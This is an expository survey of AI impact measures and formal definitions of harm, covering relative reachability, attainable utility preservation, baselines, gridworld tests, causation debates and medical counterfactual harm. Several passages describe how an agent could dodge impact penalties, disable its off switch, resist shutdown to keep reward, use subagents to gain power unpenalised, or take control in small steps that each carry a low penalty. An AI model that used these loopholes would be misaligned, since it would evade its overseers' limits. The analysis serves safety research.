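Relative reachability was meant to solve the problem of the hundred vases, but it works only for the first few vases. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so after ten, breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001 in total to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about. Attainable utility gives sensible penalties in this example, but only because someone chose one goal per vase, which is close to the list of things to protect that designers wanted to avoid writing. Turner conjectured that a random set of goals would be enough for advanced agents, since power is useful for nearly all goals.

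### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world also changes without the agent. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. If he eats it, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before it reaches him, which they call interference.

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested comparing the world with one where nobody switched the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues used a similar inaction baseline, in which the agent is on but does nothing from start to finish. In their sushi example, the customer also eats his sushi when the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to stop him.

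The inaction baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is on the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the agent loses 1 point for that deviation on each of the 15 remaining steps, it ends up with 35 points by leaving the vase safe. It gets nearly 50 if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

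Turner's 2018 measure avoids offsetting by using a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened had it skipped only that action. The agent is penalized for each effect once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing the effect later. But a simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will later break it, the vase is still intact one step later, so the agent isn't penalized at that point. It isn't penalized when the vase breaks either, because by then the vase would break even if the agent skipped its latest action.

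The repair is to simulate the future with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards, and compare the two. Turner compared them at the end of the agent's plan, and Krakovna and colleagues at every later step. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe a flaw in these simulations in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A robot considering a jump has to assume that it will do nothing afterwards, so it can't take its own landing into account.

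### What the gridworld tests found

In a 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of measures and baselines on small grids. They trained an agent for 10,000 attempts at each task and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score hidden from the agent recorded whether it had done what its designers wanted. Besides the sushi and vase tasks, they included one where a box blocks the agent's path. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable.

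| Relative reachability and attainable utility | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the customer's dish | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Puts the vase back, in most versions | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline because both routes received the maximum penalty. It passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty never affected its choice.

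The failures in these tests are stronger evidence than the passes, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each combination and kept the one with the best hidden score. A failure means that none of the eight worked, but a pass means only that someone who already knew the right behaviour could find one that did. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so these two tests mostly measured whether a penalty would make the agent worse. A penalty prevented damage only in the box test, where the agent without one scored 0.

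Turner had used seven grids in 2018, including one where the agent can disable its off switch to avoid being shut down before it reaches its goal. He predicted that relative reachability would fail that test, because an agent that shuts down can't reach any other state. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the test with the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under every version of either measure that penalised only losses, and left it alone under every version that also penalised gains. The outcome therefore depended on whether the measure penalised gains, not on whether it used states or goals. But penalising gains also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would want.

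Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a grid. Lindner and colleagues note that Turner and others extended attainable utility preservation to more complex simulated environments in 2020. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Publishes Blog Post on Impact Measures* (February 2019) announced a set of harder test cases about five months after Turner's proposal.

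### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that on a winding road, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. The original inaction baseline works for an agent that starts in a parked car, but not for one that takes over from a human driver at full speed. Designers could choose a safer default, such as following the road, but they would need a new one for each kind of task.

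Offsetting isn't always bad either. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Krakovna and others, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. People would want the agent to close it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, since the simulation has it do nothing afterwards, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes the agent for closing the door, because saving the vase is a change from what would happen if it did nothing.

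Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of offsetting by how the effect being undone relates to the task. The agent should close the door it opened, since that was a means to the shopping, but it should leave the vase from the conveyor belt intact, since saving it was the point of the task. They suggest using a causal model to identify the effects of completing the task, and forbidding the agent to undo those effects but no others. This works only for tasks with a definite goal state.

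The 2020 paper proposed to allow all offsetting and to keep rewarding the agent as long as the task stays done. An agent that gets 1 point a step for a safe vase has no reason to break it. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage, that some tasks are never finished, and that the agent has a reason to resist shutdown because shutdown would stop its reward.

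Even with a good baseline, someone has to choose β. The agent does nothing if β is too high and causes damage if it is too low. A cautious designer would start high and lower β until the agent does something useful. But the range of values that are both safe and useful may be very narrow, as Armstrong and Levinstein warned in 2017. If the agent is idle at β = 10, dangerous at β = 9, and safe and useful only near 9.5, a designer who goes straight from 10 to 9 will miss the values that work.

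### Flaws in the 2018 post and its comments

Turner's post described several flaws in his own measure and proposed repairs. In one case, an agent's later choices depart from its earlier plans. Suppose pressing a button may bring the agent a benefit of 0.5, and each press carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent would never plan more than five presses. But if it counts only future penalties, then after five unsuccessful presses it still compares 0.5 with 0.1 and presses again, and this could continue indefinitely. Turner proposed counting past penalties against any plan except doing nothing. A sixth press would then score 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the agent would stop.

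Another known weakness was that the 2018 version defines goals by what the agent observes. The agent could build a device that controls what it observes and keeps the score it could attain on every other goal unchanged, while it pursues its real goal without limit. The post listed this tactic, and a critic published a detailed version the same month, on 25 September. Turner responded by heavily penalising any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects for its own goal, since building such a device is a detour. This requires breaking plans into small enough actions, and he left open how to treat larger ones.

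Turner also proved that an agent can't change its prospects for its own goal without changing them for some other goal, and concluded that the agent couldn't avoid the penalty. In the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a reader called the proof unclear and gave an easier one, which uses a goal that scores 1 for every history in which the agent acted and 0 for every history in which it did nothing. Turner's list contained every goal a computer can evaluate, so it contained this one. But the same argument applies to every action, however harmless, so the theorem doesn't show that worse actions get larger penalties. Turner acknowledged that the theorem wasn't enough to make the measure robust.

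A more worrying comment described an agent that could seize control in 100 steps, where seizing control is the best way to start on any goal. Suppose each goal gives 1 point per step once the agent is in control, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. Taking the first step of the plan instead of doing nothing brings control one step closer, which raises every attainable score by about 1%. Under the 2020 formula, the penalty for that step is 0.01, and the penalties for the whole takeover add up to about 1, only twice the penalty for the drone's damaged rotor. An agent that can seize control at any time already has high attainable scores, so seizing it changes them little. The comment also described a device that would cancel even these small changes.

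### What a second robot can do

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could do later, so it can miss what another system does. Armstrong (2020) shows this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* with a robot on a grid. The robot is rewarded if someone presses a blue button, and the penalty depends on how soon it could reach a red button, which stands for a power that the designers don't want it to gain. The robot starts eight squares from the red button, and the short route to the blue button passes right beside the red one. The table compares the robot's position with the inaction baseline, assuming that rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay.

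| | Robot's distance from the red button | Attainable score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays at the start | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Robot takes the short route | 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Robot stays, and a subagent takes the short route | 8 | 0.43 | 0 |

The subagent gets just as close to the red button as the robot would have, but the formula has no term for the subagent's position. The robot avoids the penalty this way only if it can't give the subagent orders. If it could tell the subagent to press the red button, pressing the button would count as something the robot could do, and the penalty would return.

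Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions, even without a subagent. If the robot made itself unable to turn while walking, it could take the short route past the red button without ever being able to reach it.

Armstrong concluded that an agent can use subagents to become stronger than such a measure allows, but not weaker. This flaw undermines attainable utility preservation, which was meant to limit power, more than it undermines relative reachability. Naiff and Goel add that power is also a problem for relative reachability, because a very powerful agent can do great harm and still keep every state within reach. They also point out that an agent could persuade a person to do what a subagent would have done.

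Armstrong's post came about a year and a half after Turner's. But a commenter in 2018 had already seen part of the problem, imagining an agent that releases a subagent to kill everyone and replace them with robots that behave the same way.

An older proposal from Armstrong and Levinstein avoids this problem by comparing billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with their values in the baseline. A change in a feature counts the same regardless of who caused it. But someone again has to make a list, this time of the features to compare.

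### Whether impact can be measured without values

In 2018 Turner listed 16 properties that an impact measure should have and ticked all of them for his own measure, with a tick meaning anything from "probably true" to "provably true". One of the properties was that the measure shouldn't depend on human values. He also wrote that the mathematics probably still didn't capture quite what he wanted, and that he didn't consider the measure safe for very advanced AI.

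Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that it is hard for a measure to be objective (independent of values), safe (preventing every catastrophe) and useful at once. He pointed out that a trivial measure meets nearly all of Turner's requirements. If the agent's utility is never more than 1, and every action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 1.01, the agent will never do anything. This measure is safe and needs no human values, but it makes the agent useless.

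Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant shows why values matter. Suppose one process releases 10 kilograms of oxygen and another releases 2 kilograms of toxic gas for the same output. If the penalty depends on the mass of the waste, the agent chooses the toxic process. Changing β doesn't help, because a higher β only makes the agent more likely to shut the plant down. Naiff and Goel describe a larger case, also from Armstrong, in which an AI's actions slightly shift the Earth and so alter the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone would have a trivial impact by comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass.

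Turner replied to Shah that nobody had yet described a terrible outcome with a low objective impact. He added that nobody had found a goal his agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way, though the measure would rule out some methods. Shah answered that if a formula doesn't capture the underlying concept, he would expect a bad case to exist even if nobody could think of one. He wanted an argument that covered all cases. Armstrong's later robot example supported Shah's view of the formula, but it doesn't show that every objective measure must fail.

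Victoria Krakovna, the relative reachability paper's lead author, came to agree with Shah. In May 2021, on the podcast AXRP, she said that a measure independent of values probably couldn't be useful in the way researchers want. The host, Daniel Filan, had asked how a measure could distinguish a deliberate hurricane over an important city from other changes to the climate, except by how much people care about them.

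An impact measure that depends on some values may still be easier to build than an agent that shares all our values. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. A cautious designer could also count an action as impactful if anyone considers it so.

Turner became more doubtful about how useful impact measures would be in practice. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (2019), he noted that competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety measures, especially ones that slow them down. By 2020 he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, and valued the research mainly for clarifying ideas such as power and impact.

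He also published probabilities for several of his claims that year. He gave a 65% chance that some version of attainable utility preservation would solve the side-effects problem for agents less capable than people, across a very wide range of real tasks. He gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. He was 85% confident in the idea behind his measure, that an agent won't cause a catastrophe if it doesn't gain power. That figure assumes that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly by making agents seek power.

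## Definitions of harm

A definition of harm should count only changes that leave somebody worse off, whereas an impact measure counts changes to the world regardless of whom they affect. The usual philosophical definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it.

Philosophers knew of serious counterexamples long before anyone turned this account into a formula for AI. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss the main ones:

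- Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so under the account the heart attack did him no harm.
- Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account counts this as a harm, although Batman only failed to benefit him.
- Someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. This omission does seem harmful, so we can't fix the golf club case by ruling that inaction never harms anyone.

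The first two come from the philosophical literature of the 2010s. Ben Bradley, who described the Batman case in 2012, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved concepts.

### What counts as a cause

The heart attack case is a problem for definitions of causation too. Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

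In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed applying the test in an imagined variation of what happened. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw, so her throw is a cause. They restricted the permitted variations so that Billy's throw would not also count as a cause.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes how counterexamples led to two revisions of the definition. In the first counterexample, A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C kills a prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death because, if B had fired and C had not, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded the gun. The 2005 definition also requires that the prisoner still die when only some of these changes are made. If the only change is that C doesn't fire, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is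 not a cause.

In another case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The 2005 version counts the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because the antidote would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, called the definition's failure in such cases a "serious defect" and added a ranking of imagined situations by how normal they are. He also showed that the 2005 version lacks a mathematical property that he and Pearl had claimed for it.

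Under the 2015 version, when we ask what would have happened without the supposed cause, we may hold some of the other facts fixed, but only as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause.

| Supposed cause | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, of the broken bottle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
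| Loading the unused gun, of the death | Yes | No | No |
| Antidote to absent poison, of survival | Yes | Yes | Only part of a cause |
| Antidote that prompted the poisoning, of survival | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last case, the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Most people would not credit the bodyguard with saving anyone, but the bodyguard gets credit under all three versions. Halpern wrote that he knew no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and that he could at best hope to show that it is useful.

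### Two formal definitions from 2022

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare each action with a default action. If U is the person's utility,

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(action))

benefit = average of max(0, U(action) − U(default))

Both utilities are for the same person in the same circumstances. Everyone's gain or loss enters exactly one of the two averages, so benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that cares especially about harm can maximise

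expected utility − λ × harm

where λ is its harm aversion. With λ = 0, it maximises expected utility as usual.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its harm is zero. Half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so its harm is 10%, and Treatment 1 scores higher for any λ above zero.

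They also applied the measure to a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. A dose lower than the one with the largest average effect reduced harm by 90% but reduced the effect by only 2%.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. Under their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than the default level.
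2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one, in the 2015 sense of "cause".

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), measures harm as the shortfall from the default level, or from the better outcome if that is lower. Suppose a waiter can normally expect a $20 tip, but Alice has only $5 in cash. She does him no harm by leaving $5, but if she leaves $1, the harm is the utility of the missing $4.

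Each approach can handle the older cases. For the heart attack, Beckers and colleagues hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman. On that assumption, he would have lived without the heart attack, so it harmed him. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, and ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. For the golf clubs, one approach makes keeping them the default action, and the other sets the default utility at having no clubs. If Robin had paid for the clubs in advance, both approaches could change the default so that he counts as harmed. Both can treat the broken promise the same way, with watered plants as the default.

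This flexibility makes the definitions hard to test, because someone who already knows the answer they want can choose a default that produces it. Richens and colleagues give two stories with identical causal models. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. They want the theft to count as harm and the shooting not to, so they ignore the effect on the second wrongdoer only in the first story. Beckers and colleagues object that the theory doesn't determine when to do this. But their own default utility also varies, and they accept that withholding a tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not in Europe.

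Each side also has a counterexample to the other's definition. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who leaves a soldier to drown. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so he dies either way. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because a rescue would have worked if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire. Beckers and colleagues' counterexample is a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and whose patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default for that question is no treatment.

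The two definitions also give different numbers for the treatments above. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die. Beckers and colleagues count only the four fifths of them whom Treatment 2 would have saved, so they put the harm of Treatment 1 at 16%. They count all the deaths from Treatment 2, so its harm is 20%. By the same reasoning, I calculate a harm of 46% for not treating anyone, since half the patients die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of them.

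Beckers and colleagues point out that if no treatment is the default, leaving everyone untreated harms nobody, so someone minimising only harm would prefer it to Treatment 2. The agent that Richens and colleagues describe also counts benefit, and λ is the weight it gives to harm. It scores no treatment at 0.5 and Treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ, so it withholds Treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

### A cycle among tuberculosis treatments

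A simpler version of counterfactual harm has a different problem when there are more than two treatments. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example in which patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that may later become active. The six possible outcomes have utilities from 1 to 6.

| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
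|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | | |
| TB resistant to strong antibiotics | 2 | | 1/2 | |
| TB resistant to weak antibiotics | 3 | | | 5/6 |
| Latent TB | 4 | 5/6 | | |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | | 1/2 | |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | | | 1/6 |
| Expected utility | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A trial shows how often each outcome occurs under each treatment, but not which outcome a given patient would have had under another treatment. It therefore gives only a range for the share of patients a treatment harms. For example, strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only if the patient develops TB that resists them and would otherwise have had latent TB. Half the patients on strong antibiotics develop resistant TB, but up to a sixth of all patients could be people who developed it and would otherwise have died, so they are better off. The share harmed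 is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2, and everyone else benefits.

| Comparison | Share who do better with the first option |
|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics and no treatment | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Weak antibiotics and strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| No treatment and weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 |

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms. They can then move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and from strong antibiotics to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so under the same rule the doctors would return to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from work on dice that beat each other in a circle.

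The table below gives every patient's outcome under every treatment, with healthier patients towards the top, so missing information about individual patients isn't the cause.

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each step around the circle now helps exactly two thirds of patients and harms one third. The cycle would remain even under a rule that counted each harm as much as two benefits. Sawant and Stensrud's appendix lists a full cure for the third group with weak antibiotics, but this appears to be a mistake, because only a utility of 3 matches the shares in their trials.

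### How far the cycle reaches

Sawant and Stensrud formally define a treatment as counterfactually harmful if it would leave any patients worse off than the existing treatment would. In this example, every treatment is harmful by that definition when compared with any other. The cycle comes from the switching rule, which compares treatments with whichever one doctors adopted most recently.

A fixed default removes it. The next table uses the same patients and gives the share that each treatment harms, depending on the default.

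| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The three treatments in each row can be ranked without a cycle because each gets a single number. But the default treatment always comes first, and changing the default also changes the order of the other two. People who disagree about the default will therefore disagree about which treatment ranks first.

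Weighing harms by their size also removes the cycle, even if the default keeps changing. With λ = 0, Richens and colleagues' measure compares treatments only by expected utility, and here all three tie. For a larger λ, suppose doctors switch treatments only if the gain in expected utility is at least λ times the harm. If two switches in a row meet this condition, their total gain is at least λ times their total harm. Switching directly from the first treatment to the third gives the same total gain, and nobody loses more than they would over the two steps, so the direct switch meets the condition too.

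In the TB example, this rule rejects every switch when λ is above zero, because each one harms some patients and none raises expected utility. The doctors always keep their current treatment, which is consistent but gives that treatment an advantage it may not deserve.

Sawant and Stensrud conclude that the conventional notion of counterfactual harm is inadequate for choosing between treatments when there are more than two possible outcomes. The example supports this for rules that count people, but not for the measure that Richens and colleagues proposed, even though Sawant and Stensrud cite the Richens paper as one that uses the notion. Sawant and Stensrud do recognise that ignoring the size of each harm is part of the problem.

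Sawant and Stensrud prefer what they call interventionist harm, which exists when a treatment has lower expected utility than the existing one. This definition can't produce a cycle, but somebody has to choose the utilities. Strong antibiotics rank first if a cure is worth far more than any form of TB, but giving no treatment ranks first if latent TB is nearly as good as a cure. They note that a suitable choice of utilities can produce any ranking of the three options.

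Cycles of harm were known before 2025. *Quantifying Harm* recounts one that the philosopher Alastair Norcross described in 1998. One premature death seems worse than five million headaches, and the headaches seem worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death by driving to buy painkillers. Yet exposing five million people to the same risk from poisonous gas seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues argue that the cycle arises because people nearly ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the risk from gas. This explains the judgements but doesn't justify them, since the expected number of deaths is five in both cases.

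### The dispute over unobservable outcomes

Doctors usually recommend a treatment if it raises the average chance of recovery. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argued in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) that doctors should also consider how many patients it would save and how many it would kill. A randomised trial measures only the difference between these two numbers. If 65% of patients recover with treatment and 60% without, the treatment might save 5% and kill nobody, or save 40% and kill 35%.

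Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn objected in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) that nobody can observe a treatment's effect on an individual, even after the treatment. A treated patient who dies might have died anyway. They would base the decision on the average effect. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid called Mueller and Pearl's approach "utterly meaningless" and saw a similar danger in counterfactual definitions of algorithmic fairness.

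Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud added a practical objection in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023). When the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will generally let more people die. Suppose the treatment above saves 15% of patients and kills 10%, and the policy counts each death it causes as much as two deaths it prevents. Doctors following this policy would withhold the treatment, and five more patients in every hundred would die.

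Someone who accepts "first, do no harm" could reply that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues point out that the average-effect rule is the case where λ = 0, so part of the disagreement is moral and no data could settle it. The average-effect rule has the advantage that a trial can measure everything it uses.

Mueller and Pearl's best argument is that other data can reveal something about individuals. Suppose 10% of patients in a trial die whether or not they get a drug. The drug might affect nobody, or it might kill some patients and save the same number of others. Now suppose that similar patients who choose for themselves all survive. If the drug affected nobody, 10% of them would have died too, so the drug must affect some people.

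In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the comparison is unfair, because an analysis of average effects can use the same information. Suppose half the patients would choose the drug. These patients all survive when they take it, so all the deaths in the treated arm are among those who would have refused it. In that group, the drug raises the death rate from zero to 20%, which is an ordinary average effect. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether there is harm.

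That proof is a strong answer to the claim that only counterfactuals can detect harm, but it doesn't establish how much harm there is or how much weight it deserves. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) calculates the largest λ at which treatment is still justified by dividing the average effect by the highest harm rate that fits the data. If 65% of patients recover with treatment and 60% without it, harm could be as high as 35%, so the limit is 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. If evidence showed that harm was at most 10%, the limit would rise to 0.5.

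Richens and colleagues make a broader case for counterfactuals by proving that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions and their actual outcomes will lead an agent to choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. But the theorem uses their own counterfactual definition of harm, so it gives Dawid and Senn little reason to change their minds.

### Use in AI research and in law

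AI researchers have kept building on counterfactual harm during this dispute. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a version of it to study what an AI system believes about the harm its decisions cause, and proves limits on how much an observer can infer from the system's behaviour. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to a series of decisions with several possible actions. It defines the share of people an action harms and the average size of their loss, but concentrates on the share, the kind of measure used in Sawant and Stensrud's example. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) cited that example within five months.

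Practical safety work often lists types of harm instead of defining harm formally. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in AI agents, sorts harms into categories such as privacy, financial and physical harm. One category includes inaction and missed opportunities, so an agent that fails to get its user a good deal could count as harmful, even though many philosophers would call this a failure to benefit the user.

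The law also tends to leave "harm" undefined. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, and noted that stakeholders had asked for a definition. Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines "risk" by the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't define "harm". The Act's introductory text mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm without specifying what to compare a person's situation with when judging whether they were harmed.

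The omission could matter in a case like the one Beckers and colleagues describe. A self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but its designers allow ten seconds for a driver to take over. The car steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob, much less badly than if it had done nothing. By that comparison, the car helped him. But Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the other car if it had alerted him. If he is right and an alert is the proper comparison, the car harmed him. The law commissions of the United Kingdom have recommended that manufacturers, not drivers, be responsible for such crashes. That would decide whom Bob can blame, but not which comparison a court should make.

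## When each flaw was found and why adoption did not wait

Philosophers had described the main problems with counterfactual harm about ten years before AI researchers wrote it as a formula. The table compares this case with the other seven. "First known flaw" means the earliest published one, which isn't always the worst.

| Definition | Stated | First known flaw | Found by | Furthest adoption | Kind of failure | Repair |
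|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group fairness criteria | 1966–76, and again by 2016 | 1971: criteria conflict | Thorndike, Darlington | Software; law for parity | Cannot hold together | Separate conditions for scores and labels, 2021 |
| Four-fifths rule | 1978; as a formula, 2014 | 1978: misleads with small numbers | The four agencies | Law and software | Too strict and too weak | Exceptions in the 1978 text, missing from the formula |
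| Counterfactual fairness | 2017 | 2017: data can't identify the causal model | Kusner and colleagues | Later definitions | Too strict | Path-specific versions, 2017; ranges, 2025 |
| Robustness as distance | 2014 | 2018: misses changes that real attackers make | Gilmer and colleagues | Benchmarks | Too strict and too weak | Removing pictures that people misread, 2024 |
| Corrigibility | 2014 | 2014: indifferent agents build unstoppable machines | Soares and colleagues | Later definitions | Too weak | Partial, 2016 and 2023 |
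| Off-switch game | 2016 | 2016: a confident robot overrides people who err | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Later definitions | Fails outside its assumptions | Reward for waiting, 2025 |
| Impact measures | 2018 | 2018: agents can dodge the penalty | Turner and his commenters | Later definitions | Fails under optimisation | New baselines; subagents still a problem |
| Harm | 2022 | By 2012: Batman's heart attack | Bradley | Later definitions | Too strict and too weak | Default actions or utilities, 2022 |

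In seven of the eight cases, someone had published a flaw by the year the formula entered AI research. Only robustness spread for years before anyone published a flaw in it. These dates don't support the claim that definitions spread before anyone tests them.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that definitions often spread before anyone finds their worst flaw. The proof that counterfactual fairness can force a college to admit students by lottery came five years after the definition. Holtman's example of a car factory that lobbies came more than five years after the corrigibility conditions. But researchers can't reasonably delay adoption until someone finds the worst flaw, because they don't know in advance that there is one.

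### Flaws known earlier in another field

Machine learning researchers proved in 2016 what Darlington had largely proved in 1971. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote a 1976 paper by Richard Sawyer, Nancy Cole and James Cole that comes close to describing the COMPAS dispute. A college that treats applicants with equal predictions equally won't give equal chances to applicants who would do equally well, and vice versa. Hardt and colleagues noted in 2016 that scores and outcomes can't distinguish a fair process from an unfair one. Anne Anastasi had made a similar point in 1961, when she wrote that no test score can "reveal the origin of the behavior it reflects."

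Harm was an exception, because both groups that formalised it in 2022 knew the philosophers' counterexamples and used them as test cases. Their definitions therefore handle Batman's heart attack and the golf clubs. Later critics mostly found new flaws or disputed how to choose the default.

The four-fifths rule is the strangest case, because its exceptions were in the same regulation as the 80% threshold. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) say it is incorrect to equate disparate impact with the threshold, which is only the first step of a legal procedure. Two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the 2014 formula. Three years later, most of the toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed still suggested the four-fifths rule.

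Selbst and colleagues also write that many researchers in the field already knew that formulas leave out much of what fairness means in law and philosophy. Ignorance is therefore a better explanation for why the theorem was repeated than for why the formula was adopted.

### Flaws published with the definition

Soares et al. proposed utility indifference and showed in the same paper that it fails. Kusner et al., Turner, and Hadfield-Menell et al. also published limitations alongside their proposals. Later researchers who worked on these ideas were mostly trying to fix them, which is reasonable.

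Researchers paid less attention to the standard they were trying to meet. Readers of the 2014 report knew that utility indifference failed the five conditions, but few asked whether an agent that met all five would be corrigible. Holtman built such an agent before he found that it could still lobby. The same thing happened in robustness research, where many defences were broken by attacks that stayed inside the norm ball before Jacobsen and colleagues asked people whether the altered pictures still deserved their labels.

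This division of labour is natural, because a researcher who breaks a defence has a clear result under the field's rules, while one who challenges those rules has to argue about what "robust" should mean. *Rigor in AI* (2025) notes that discussions of research quality in AI largely overlook whether the concepts are clear.

### Flaws found after wide use

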